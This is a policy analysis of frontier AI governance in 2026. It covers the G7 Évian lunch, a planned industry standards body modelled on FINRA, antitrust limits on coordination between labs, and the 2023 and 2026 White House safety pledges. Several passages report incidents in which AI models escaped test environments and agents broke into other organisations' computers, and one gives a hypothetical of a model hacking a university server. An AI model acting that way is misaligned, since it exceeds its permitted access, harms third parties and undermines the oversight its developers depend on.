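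The five guest countries were somewhat better off because their leaders could speak. Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026) records Modi's argument that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that access to frontier models should therefore be "broad and inclusive". He proposed common standards and testing frameworks, citing civil aviation and shipping as examples of global rules that work. He also wanted the benefits of AI to reach the whole Global South. But he asked for access for cyber defence on behalf of "democratic nations", which would exclude many of the countries whose security he had called inseparable from everyone else's.

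Guests also did not help draft the G7's commitments. The leaders' statement reflects discussion "between G7 members", who had benefited from exchanging views with their partners. It lists Egypt, Kenya and South Korea as supporters, but not India or Brazil.

### Altman's plea and the seating plan

Altman's best-known line at the lunch was his request that governments not cede their responsibilities to labs like his. TAG24's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman urges G7 leaders to "not cede responsibilities"* quotes excerpts in which he told the leaders that labs build the technology, but citizens of free countries make the rules. He argued that technologists know a lot about AI but have no special wisdom about humanity.

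At the lunch, Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Salesforce's Marc Benioff. Altman met one-to-one with many of the leaders. Amodei, Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang each posed for a photograph with Macron, sitting where a visiting president normally would. Axios called the scene "jarring" and described the executives as peers of the heads of state. The Policy Center for the New South (2026), a Moroccan think tank, wrote of "a new seat at the table".

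The source of the ideas deserves more attention than the seating. Governments need to talk to the people who build frontier models to write sensible rules for them, and Macron was open about the guest list. But the plans for a coalition, a standards body and a forum came from the executives, while the leaders brought only one cautious paragraph on frontier AI. Governments will be starting from the companies' proposals, though they may well change them.

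Altman told the leaders that OpenAI, as an American company, would follow American law while recognising the sovereignty of the other democracies present. If so, American citizens make most of OpenAI's rules. French and Kenyan citizens can regulate how people use ChatGPT in their own countries, but they have little say over how OpenAI trains a model or when it decides that one is safe to release. Altman's plea is still useful to critics, because he has publicly asked governments to take charge and will find it awkward to complain when one of them does.

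### Brookings: accept the offer, but make it enforceable

Two weeks after the lunch, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the leaders should accept the executives' proposal but change its terms. He said governments and civil society must help write the standards, and companies must be required to follow them. He considered the proposal self-serving because companies want one set of rules instead of many, but he accepted that as a legitimate concern.

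Wheeler also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, as well as technical questions. He argues that technical standards alone would solve the companies' problem and let governments look busy. Under his rules, for instance, application developers should be able to connect to the big models, and smaller firms should be able to get computing power. Auditors would check whether companies complied. These measures would mainly promote competition. They would do little to stop a model from helping someone plan a cyberattack, the danger that first brought frontier AI to the leaders' attention.

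Wheeler takes his two models from finance. The first is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that fail to meet them can end up on a blacklist that makes banks wary of dealing with them. The second is the Basel Committee, whose Basel III standards set how much capital banks should hold. Central bankers from a group of countries slightly larger than the G7 founded the committee in 1974. It produced Basel III after the 2008 crisis, which is when Wheeler mistakenly says the G7 created the committee. The error doesn't affect his main point, which is that neither body can make law, but banks and governments treat their standards as close to compulsory.

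The examples also show how legislatures and the public could have a say. Basel III had no legal force until members wrote it into their own rules. The EU did so through legislation that the European Parliament could amend, and American regulators published drafts and took public comments. Experts could likewise draft a G7 standard for frontier models, and legislatures could decide whether to adopt it. Wheeler doesn't ask for a legislative vote, but his second condition will usually require one, because governments generally need a statute to enforce a standard against a company.

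Finance has its own legitimacy problem, though. Legislators receive international standards more or less finished and come under heavy pressure not to depart from them. The Financial Action Task Force also lists non-member countries for failing to meet rules they had no part in writing. An AI version could easily do the same, especially if the penalty were loss of access to models. That would penalise countries that import models, whereas Wheeler wants the penalty to fall on the labs. A government that took up his proposal would first need to settle who should be penalised.

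### The six questions

Twelve companies, the G7 leaders, two EU presidents and five guest governments took part in the lunch. Some released their own remarks, but nobody published a record of the discussion, and the summit's texts do not mention the coalition. The participants needed no legal authority to discuss a coalition, but to make it work, each member would have to use its own export-control law to keep chips from China.

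No legislature voted on any of the proposals, and there is nothing yet to enforce. In practice the US government decides who gets access to American models, with or without a coalition.

Even if the two EU presidents count as representing all 27 member states, the lunch covered only about 36 of the 193 members of the United Nations. All 193 could attend the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva three weeks later, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Some experts whom Tanner and colleagues convened afterwards thought the dialogue was the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, whereas the president and three members of his cabinet had gone to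 Évian. The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

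## The companies' plan for their own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write common safety standards for the most capable models. At Évian, Demis Hassabis suggested a standards body overseen by the federal government. SAFA grew out of that suggestion, but the three companies have since gone ahead without the government.

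SAFA was still a plan in December 2026, with no reliable report that it had opened or appointed a chief executive. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Most of what the public knows comes from that report, which relies on unnamed sources.

### How the government dropped out

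Four weeks after the Évian lunch, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private regulator of stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit those models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could cover open and closed models from any country, and the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary.

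Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent and that he wanted the body working "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei instead preferred a federal agency with the power from the start to block a release, as an aviation regulator can ground a plane, while Altman wanted an international forum similar to the UN's nuclear watchdog. OpenAI had also called for a stronger CAISI in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

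The White House was interested for a while. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to oversee the new body. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

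*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, connects the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together.

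All three companies had asked for some kind of public authority, and the executive branch handed the job back to them, so they didn't set out to escape the government. That is a point in their favour, but it doesn't make the result any more democratic, because Congress hadn't voted on either the public version or the private one.

### What SAFA would do

The working group has four main tasks in mind for SAFA:

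- support tests by outside evaluators before a model's release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out what the companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises
- set qualifications for independent auditors

Common rules on incidents would be useful. If an AI agent got out of its test environment and into another company's server, one developer might announce it within days, while another might file it as a minor bug. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak* says the planned rules would define which incidents count as serious and what information a company should share. The rules could also make it harder for a company to advertise an "independent" test by an auditor with no relevant skills.

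The group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that some in the industry doubt CAISI has enough money and expertise. Some members want SAFA to run its own tests as well. Congress could meet at least part of that need by giving CAISI a larger budget, and a public agency would then own the test results.

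Nobody has announced who would pay for SAFA, though the founders are the obvious candidates. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but use only outside money to write the standards. This division is sensible because a company has much more to gain from influencing the definition of "safe" than from influencing the choice of servers.

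People under discussion for the top posts include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. According to ETV Bharat, the companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but had not contacted everyone on the list. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, but Barnes would be advising on standards for organisations like her own, and Christiano has ties to one of the founding companies, so SAFA would need clear rules on conflicts of interest.

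Membership is also unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably not be included in the first round of assessments. Their models could come under SAFA's standards later if they became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold, and it is unclear whether those developers would have a vote on it.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit company, but it operates within a system that Congress created. A 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act let associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their members. Since 1983, the law has required most firms that trade securities for the public to join such an association. In practice that means FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

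FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it, takes public comments, and then approves or rejects it. Some routine changes take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. If FINRA punishes a broker, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for most brokers | Voluntary; terms undecided |
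| New rules | The SEC publishes them for comment and can reject them | No outside approval |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Undecided; Hassabis suggested an independent majority |
| Funding | Mainly fees from members | Not announced; Hassabis expected industry to pay most of it |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | None announced |
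| Public supervisor | The SEC, which Congress created and can question | None |

So SAFA would mainly borrow industry self-regulation from FINRA, without the public supervision that makes it easier to accept in finance. The founders could still copy some of the safeguards voluntarily, such as by publishing draft standards for comment or hiring an independent panel to hear appeals.

FINRA has many critics, although the SEC oversees it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses it of favouring the brokers who fund it, and Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find paying fines cheaper than following the rules. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation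 firms, so it may have a professional interest in finding fault. Still, SAFA's members would have more influence over their regulator than brokers have over FINRA.

The government would probably need a new law to supply the missing supervision later. Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. That is too strong, since the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders and the FTC supervises one for horse racing. But in each case Congress passed a law for that industry. No such law covers frontier AI, and a president could not force every developer to join SAFA just by praising it in an executive order.

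### Why courts worry about private regulators

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president. Courts have inferred that neither may give government power to private parties without public supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the interests of the people making the rules were often opposed to those of the people who had to obey them. A small AI developer could make a similar objection if Google helped set the standards it had to follow.

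*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* applied this concern to FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine, a brokerage in Utah, had misused customers' money and securities. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and told it to stop the misconduct. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA accused it of violating the order and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision.

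Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have destroyed Alpine's business before the SEC could correct any mistake, so a private company would in practice have made the final decision on who could work in the industry. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The court let FINRA's proceeding continue on that condition, and it did not hold that FINRA itself was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

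A purely voluntary SAFA would hardly raise this problem, because it would have no government power to misuse. Hassabis's second stage would raise it, because if a model had to pass SAFA's tests before its American release, failing them would have roughly the same effect on a developer as expulsion would have had on Alpine. A public agency would probably need the power to review the standards in advance and to review a refusal before it did irreversible harm.

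However, the constitutional doctrine does not cover private bodies that acquire great power without a statute. Insurers, banks and hospitals might refuse to buy a model without a SAFA certificate. A developer that failed the test would then lose much of its market and have no government agency like the SEC to appeal to.

### When rivals may agree

Antitrust law applies to private bodies and limits what the three companies can agree on. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output. They treat most technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

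Antitrust law would probably allow companies to share a method for measuring whether a model can write malware. Agreeing to delay their next models is much riskier because it resembles a limit on output, and safety may not be a sufficient excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable, and that such arguments belong in Congress. Companies that say competition is making AI unsafe would face the same reply.

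In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows that regulators can treat an agreement to hold back technology as a cartel, although the carmakers' agreement made their products worse for the public and an AI slowdown would aim to make products safer.

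Four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in an American court on 18 September 2026, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case concerns 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. Praising a rival's essay is fairly weak evidence of a binding plan, so the plaintiffs will probably need more. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or an agency for regulation.

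The companies have several legal routes:

- **Ask for a public rule.** Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, and a company that obeys a valid federal requirement is not conspiring with its rivals.
- **Ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.** The department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Its answer does not stop private lawsuits.
- **Qualify as a standards organisation.** A law of 2004 reduces the legal risk for standards bodies that are open and balanced and offer appeals. It protects the body but not the companies that take part.
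- **Use the Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor an agreement between companies for national defence, which gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must oversee the meetings and keep records.
- **Get a new exemption from Congress.**

Amodei accepted in his essay that the government would need to mediate talks between the labs, or "at least enable" them. The White House accord provides for regular safety meetings between its signatories, but the administration's approval cannot repeal the Sherman Act or bind private plaintiffs.

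There is also little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that federal agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" but also meant to crack down on unlawful collaboration (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

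AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption would be dangerous because it could protect agreements on prices or customers as well as safety. A narrow one might cover only named risks and require published minutes. To get either from Congress, the companies would have to make their case to elected representatives, which nothing else in the SAFA plan requires.

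### Speed, expertise and self-interest

The best argument for SAFA is that the people who build frontier models know the most about them and can move faster than a legislature. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, while a statute can take years to amend. An industry-funded body could also pay salaries that a government laboratory can't match. Nguyen and colleagues, who include former senior technical officials, agree that expertise has become concentrated in private companies.

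This is a good argument for letting the labs help write test methods and incident forms, but a poor one for letting them decide how much danger is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how often a model finds a working exploit in a hospital's software. Whether the public should bear that risk in return for a better coding assistant is a political question, and the engineer's employer will make money if the answer is yes. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the science of frontier testing is not settled, so a test result will often leave much room for judgement.

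SAFA's record on speed is also mixed. Hassabis spoke of "months" in July, but by December there was no sign of a working body. Congress had been slower still.

Smaller developers worry about who writes the rules. Cohere's Aidan Gomez has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Gomez competes with the labs he criticises, but aicentral describes a plausible way they could act as a cartel, since a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a rival's model may reach the market.

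Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most start-ups until they become serious competitors. But if SAFA required developers to monitor users and cut off anyone who misused a model, open-weight developers could not comply. OpenAI can do this on its own servers, but a developer cannot do it once users have downloaded the weights, so every open model would fail the requirement, however carefully it had been trained.

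Such a rule may be justified because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the model once it's released. But the founders earn most of their AI income from closed models, so they shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

Meta rejects industry-wide coordination. According to ETV Bharat, Meta thinks each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, without a public or private body in charge. This view has some merit, because if every lab relied on the same flawed test, they would all miss the same danger. Meta could also end up under rules it had no part in writing. But its alternative has no outside check, and the victims of a cyberattack cannot choose which company's model the attacker uses. It would be better to give Meta a vote on the rules, along with people who do not work for any AI company.

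Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety non-profit LawZero, understands the practical case for starting with voluntary rules. He wants a precise timetable for making them mandatory, and independent audits. Hassabis's version at least pointed toward mandatory rules. The private version includes no public commitment to making the rules mandatory, so the companies could keep them voluntary for as long as it suited them.

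### The six questions

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped plan SAFA after talks with the White House. They have published Hassabis's original proposal and some general statements, but no charter, membership terms or draft standards. A voluntary body needs no special legal authority, although antitrust law limits what its members may agree on.

Congress has not authorised SAFA or assigned anyone to supervise it. SAFA's enforcement powers are unknown. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC might act if a company breaks a promise made under the White House accord, and the same might apply to promises made by SAFA's members.

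The absent parties include open-weight developers, smaller companies, and the users and businesses that would rely on SAFA's certificates. Foreign governments are also absent, although Hassabis hopes the American framework will be a starting point for international standards. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. They would also protect funding for studying harms that neither the companies nor the security agencies have much reason to look for, such as the loss of privacy.

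## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

SAFA's founders want it to specify what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary promises. American developers made two of the best-known sets of promises at the White House, one under President Biden in 2023 and one under President Trump in 2026. Researchers have had time to check how well the companies kept the 2023 pledges, and that record is probably the best guide to what the 2026 accord will achieve.

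### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. A three-page document set out eight commitments, which the companies said they intended to keep until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

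The pledges were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than any already available, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #16* from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The July text therefore did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which was a better test for companies behind the leaders.

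*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on their public conduct. The table lists the eight commitments and their average scores.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | 35% |
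| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Store the weights safely, limit access and watch for theft by insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or similar labels for audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can and can't do, their proper uses and the results of safety tests | 64% |
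| Research on social risks | Support safety teams and research, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens | 35% |

### How the researchers scored them

The commitments do not define what counts as keeping them, so Wang and her co-authors broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered all 30 for every company. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.

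The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores partly reflect what they would have done without any pledge.

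Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The study reports the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it scores Palantir inconsistently, but at least ten companies scored zero either way. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through their 2024 testing agreements. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

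A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Other scores are too generous. Many companies received credit for watermarking because they made no audio or image models, and all 16 got a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect.

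The 53% is the share of the pledge that an outsider could confirm about 17 months after the first companies made it, so it shouldn't be read as a compliance rate. The White House had set up no way to monitor the companies, so researchers from three universities assessed them using their websites.

### The pledges after Biden

In October 2023, Biden followed the pledges with an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. Wang and her co-authors note that the pledges survived because they were the companies' own promises.

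The survival of the 2023 commitments meant little in practice. In early 2025, Anthropic removed several of them from its website without announcing it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, which credits the watchdog The Midas Project with spotting the change. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments (People of Color in Tech, 2025). In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic links its work on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting to the G7 code and other pledges, but does not cite the White House commitments in those sections.

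OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* still listed the White House commitments that summer among the "building blocks" of an American safety framework. Neither company had renounced its promises. But no official had the job of asking about them, so it took a volunteer watchdog to notice when one company's list changed.

### How the 2026 accord came about

Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax", and in September 2026 he threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. But by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments, and midterm elections were approaching. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI.

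On 29 September Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. He and six of them signed the accord: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had been among the first companies to make the 2023 pledges.

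The Cato Institute calls the document the "Joint Commitment", while other reports call it the "accord". Both names come from its full title, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. He signed an executive order the same day directing agencies to use the term where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

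### What the accord asks for

The text is only 308 words long, with a separate page for signatures. Much of it appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report from a conservative news site. Each company should put in place four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Controls should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways".
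2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

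Suppose a model in training gets onto the internet and breaks into a university's server. The company's monitoring, the first layer, should catch this. If it doesn't, the checking team should find out why, and the auditor should assess whether the repaired system would catch the next attempt. The committee would see both reports and could press the chief executive to act. A company that followed this sensible design faithfully would be safer than one that left everything to its engineers.

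Under the accord, outside auditors would examine the company's own controls, whereas the outside experts in the 2023 pledges were supposed to attack the models. Auditing the controls could catch failures that a model test would miss, such as an alarm that nobody was watching. Accepting outside auditors was also a change for the administration. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience".

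The accord's wording is less firm than its design. Under the accord, companies "should" adopt the layers, although the signatories add near the end that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The layers also contain little that was new to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which goes further than the accord.

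### What the accord leaves out

Wang and her co-authors ended their study by recommending that future pledges specify what counts as success, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public verify the results. The accord follows almost none of this advice.

The pledge is vague about the audits, its most important element. According to NDTV Profit, the text does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Business Standard points out that it also does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single way to test. One company could hire a demanding laboratory for six months while another paid a friendly consultant for a week, and both could truthfully say that an independent evaluator had assessed them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they may fill this gap themselves.

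The same four layers apply to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and to OpenAI, which mainly sells access to models. The accord covers companies "training and deploying frontier models", so it is unclear how much Nvidia has promised. Board committees also vary between companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

The public gets less information than it did under the 2023 pledges, because the accord's four layers don't include the old commitment to public reporting. Auditors report to the board committee, and neither they nor the company has to report to a government agency, Congress or anyone harmed by a model. In the university server example, the company could comply with all four layers without telling the university. The layers also omit privacy, bias and the security of model weights, the area where companies had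 performed worst.

The accord sets no deadline for hiring an auditor and no penalty for failing to hire one. Because it is only 308 words long, it could reasonably leave test methods for the signatories to agree on later. But it should have included a start date and a requirement to publish a summary of the findings, since each would have taken only one sentence.

Anyone can read the accord, which Trump posted on Truth Social. In August his officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the officials kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers.

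### The FTC investigation and the Super Intelligence Force

The Federal Trade Commission opened its investigation of the industry several weeks before Chairman Andrew Ferguson disclosed it on 30 September. *Incumbent Advantage* reports that the investigation concerns how the companies contain their AI agents and what they disclose about incidents. The FTC plans to demand documents and executive testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that examined several of the incidents, according to the paper.

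This partly makes up for the accord's weakness. The FTC can compel a company to hand over internal documents, which could include the auditors' reports. But the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the case ends in a complaint or a settlement.

A few days after the signing, Trump appointed Ferguson to the new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relationship with the AI companies. Ferguson's agency is also investigating some of those companies, and he has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out. An executive who wants to please him might struggle to tell whether more caution would help or hurt.

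Austin thinks the administration holds enforcement in reserve as a threat. As evidence, she quotes an FTC official who said, "We need to win this SI race absolutely," which is an odd priority for a consumer-protection agency. The timing proves little, though it looks suspicious, because the investigation predates the accord and the FTC had ample reason to look into companies whose agents had broken into other people's computers.

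Courts can review most of what the FTC formally does, though critics say that such leverage escapes review. If a company refuses a demand for documents, the FTC must ask a judge to enforce it, and a company that loses a case can appeal. Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon shows that a court can rule against a punitive decision even when the government cites national security.

But officials have much more freedom before that stage. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Suppose an official hints to a company that an FTC investigation will go more smoothly if the company stops talking about delaying its next model. If the company complies and the FTC ends the investigation, there is no order for a judge to review, and rivals and users may never hear about the conversation.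 Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had good reason to want any investigation to end quickly.

That example is invented. The known facts show that there is an opportunity to make such an offer, but not that anyone has made one. Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which removed the insiders most likely to object in public. Congress can still question Ferguson, and he could reduce the problem by leaving either the task force or the investigation to someone else. The critics are right about informal pressure, though largely wrong about formal penalties.

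### Is the accord a first step towards law?

Supporters of voluntary agreements often defend them as a first step, in which companies try out a rule and everyone learns what works before a legislature makes the useful parts compulsory. The accord's statement that it may make sense to codify its measures gives this defence some support. Zuckerberg called the document a starting point for industry-wide standards.

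People made the same argument in 2023, with more encouragement from the government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the pledges as something companies could do immediately while officials moved "urgently on regulatory action". The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* also expressed the hope that the pledges would set the stage for binding measures.

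The 2023 pledges led to compulsory federal rules for a while, but not to lasting ones. Biden's executive order made some reporting compulsory within about three months of the pledges, quicker than any legislature would have managed. But Trump could revoke the order with a signature because Congress had never put those duties into a statute. Three years after the first pledges, Congress still hadn't done so, and companies were signing another voluntary document at the White House.

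The 2026 version gives Congress even less to build on. Legislators can learn from a trial run only if they see the results, and the auditors report to the companies' own directors. Copying the accord into a statute would do little to help, because the law would require each company to hire an auditor of its choice, who would apply unspecified standards and report in private. Congress would still have to add a definition of independence, a deadline, a regulator and a penalty, which are the hardest parts to negotiate.

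Signs of progress since the signing are mixed. Trump made appointments to the Super Intelligence Force within days, but its job is broader than checking whether companies keep the accord. In Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act predates the accord, so it can't be counted as a result. The bipartisan bill for outside evaluators, which OpenAI supports, would put something close to the third layer into law.

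Audits are harder to track. By December 2026, a company could have hired an auditor, received a damning report and kept it secret without breaking the accord. Another could have done nothing without missing a deadline. Observers therefore can't tell from a company's silence whether it has been audited, which is a serious flaw in a document meant to reassure the public.

Two outside assessments were cautiously favourable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that tends to prefer self-regulation to new federal rules, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* found that the four commitments added little to what the companies had already promised. It suggested that the line about regular meetings could matter most, if it works as a waiver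 from antitrust law, and that the line about codification might signal a change in Trump's attitude.

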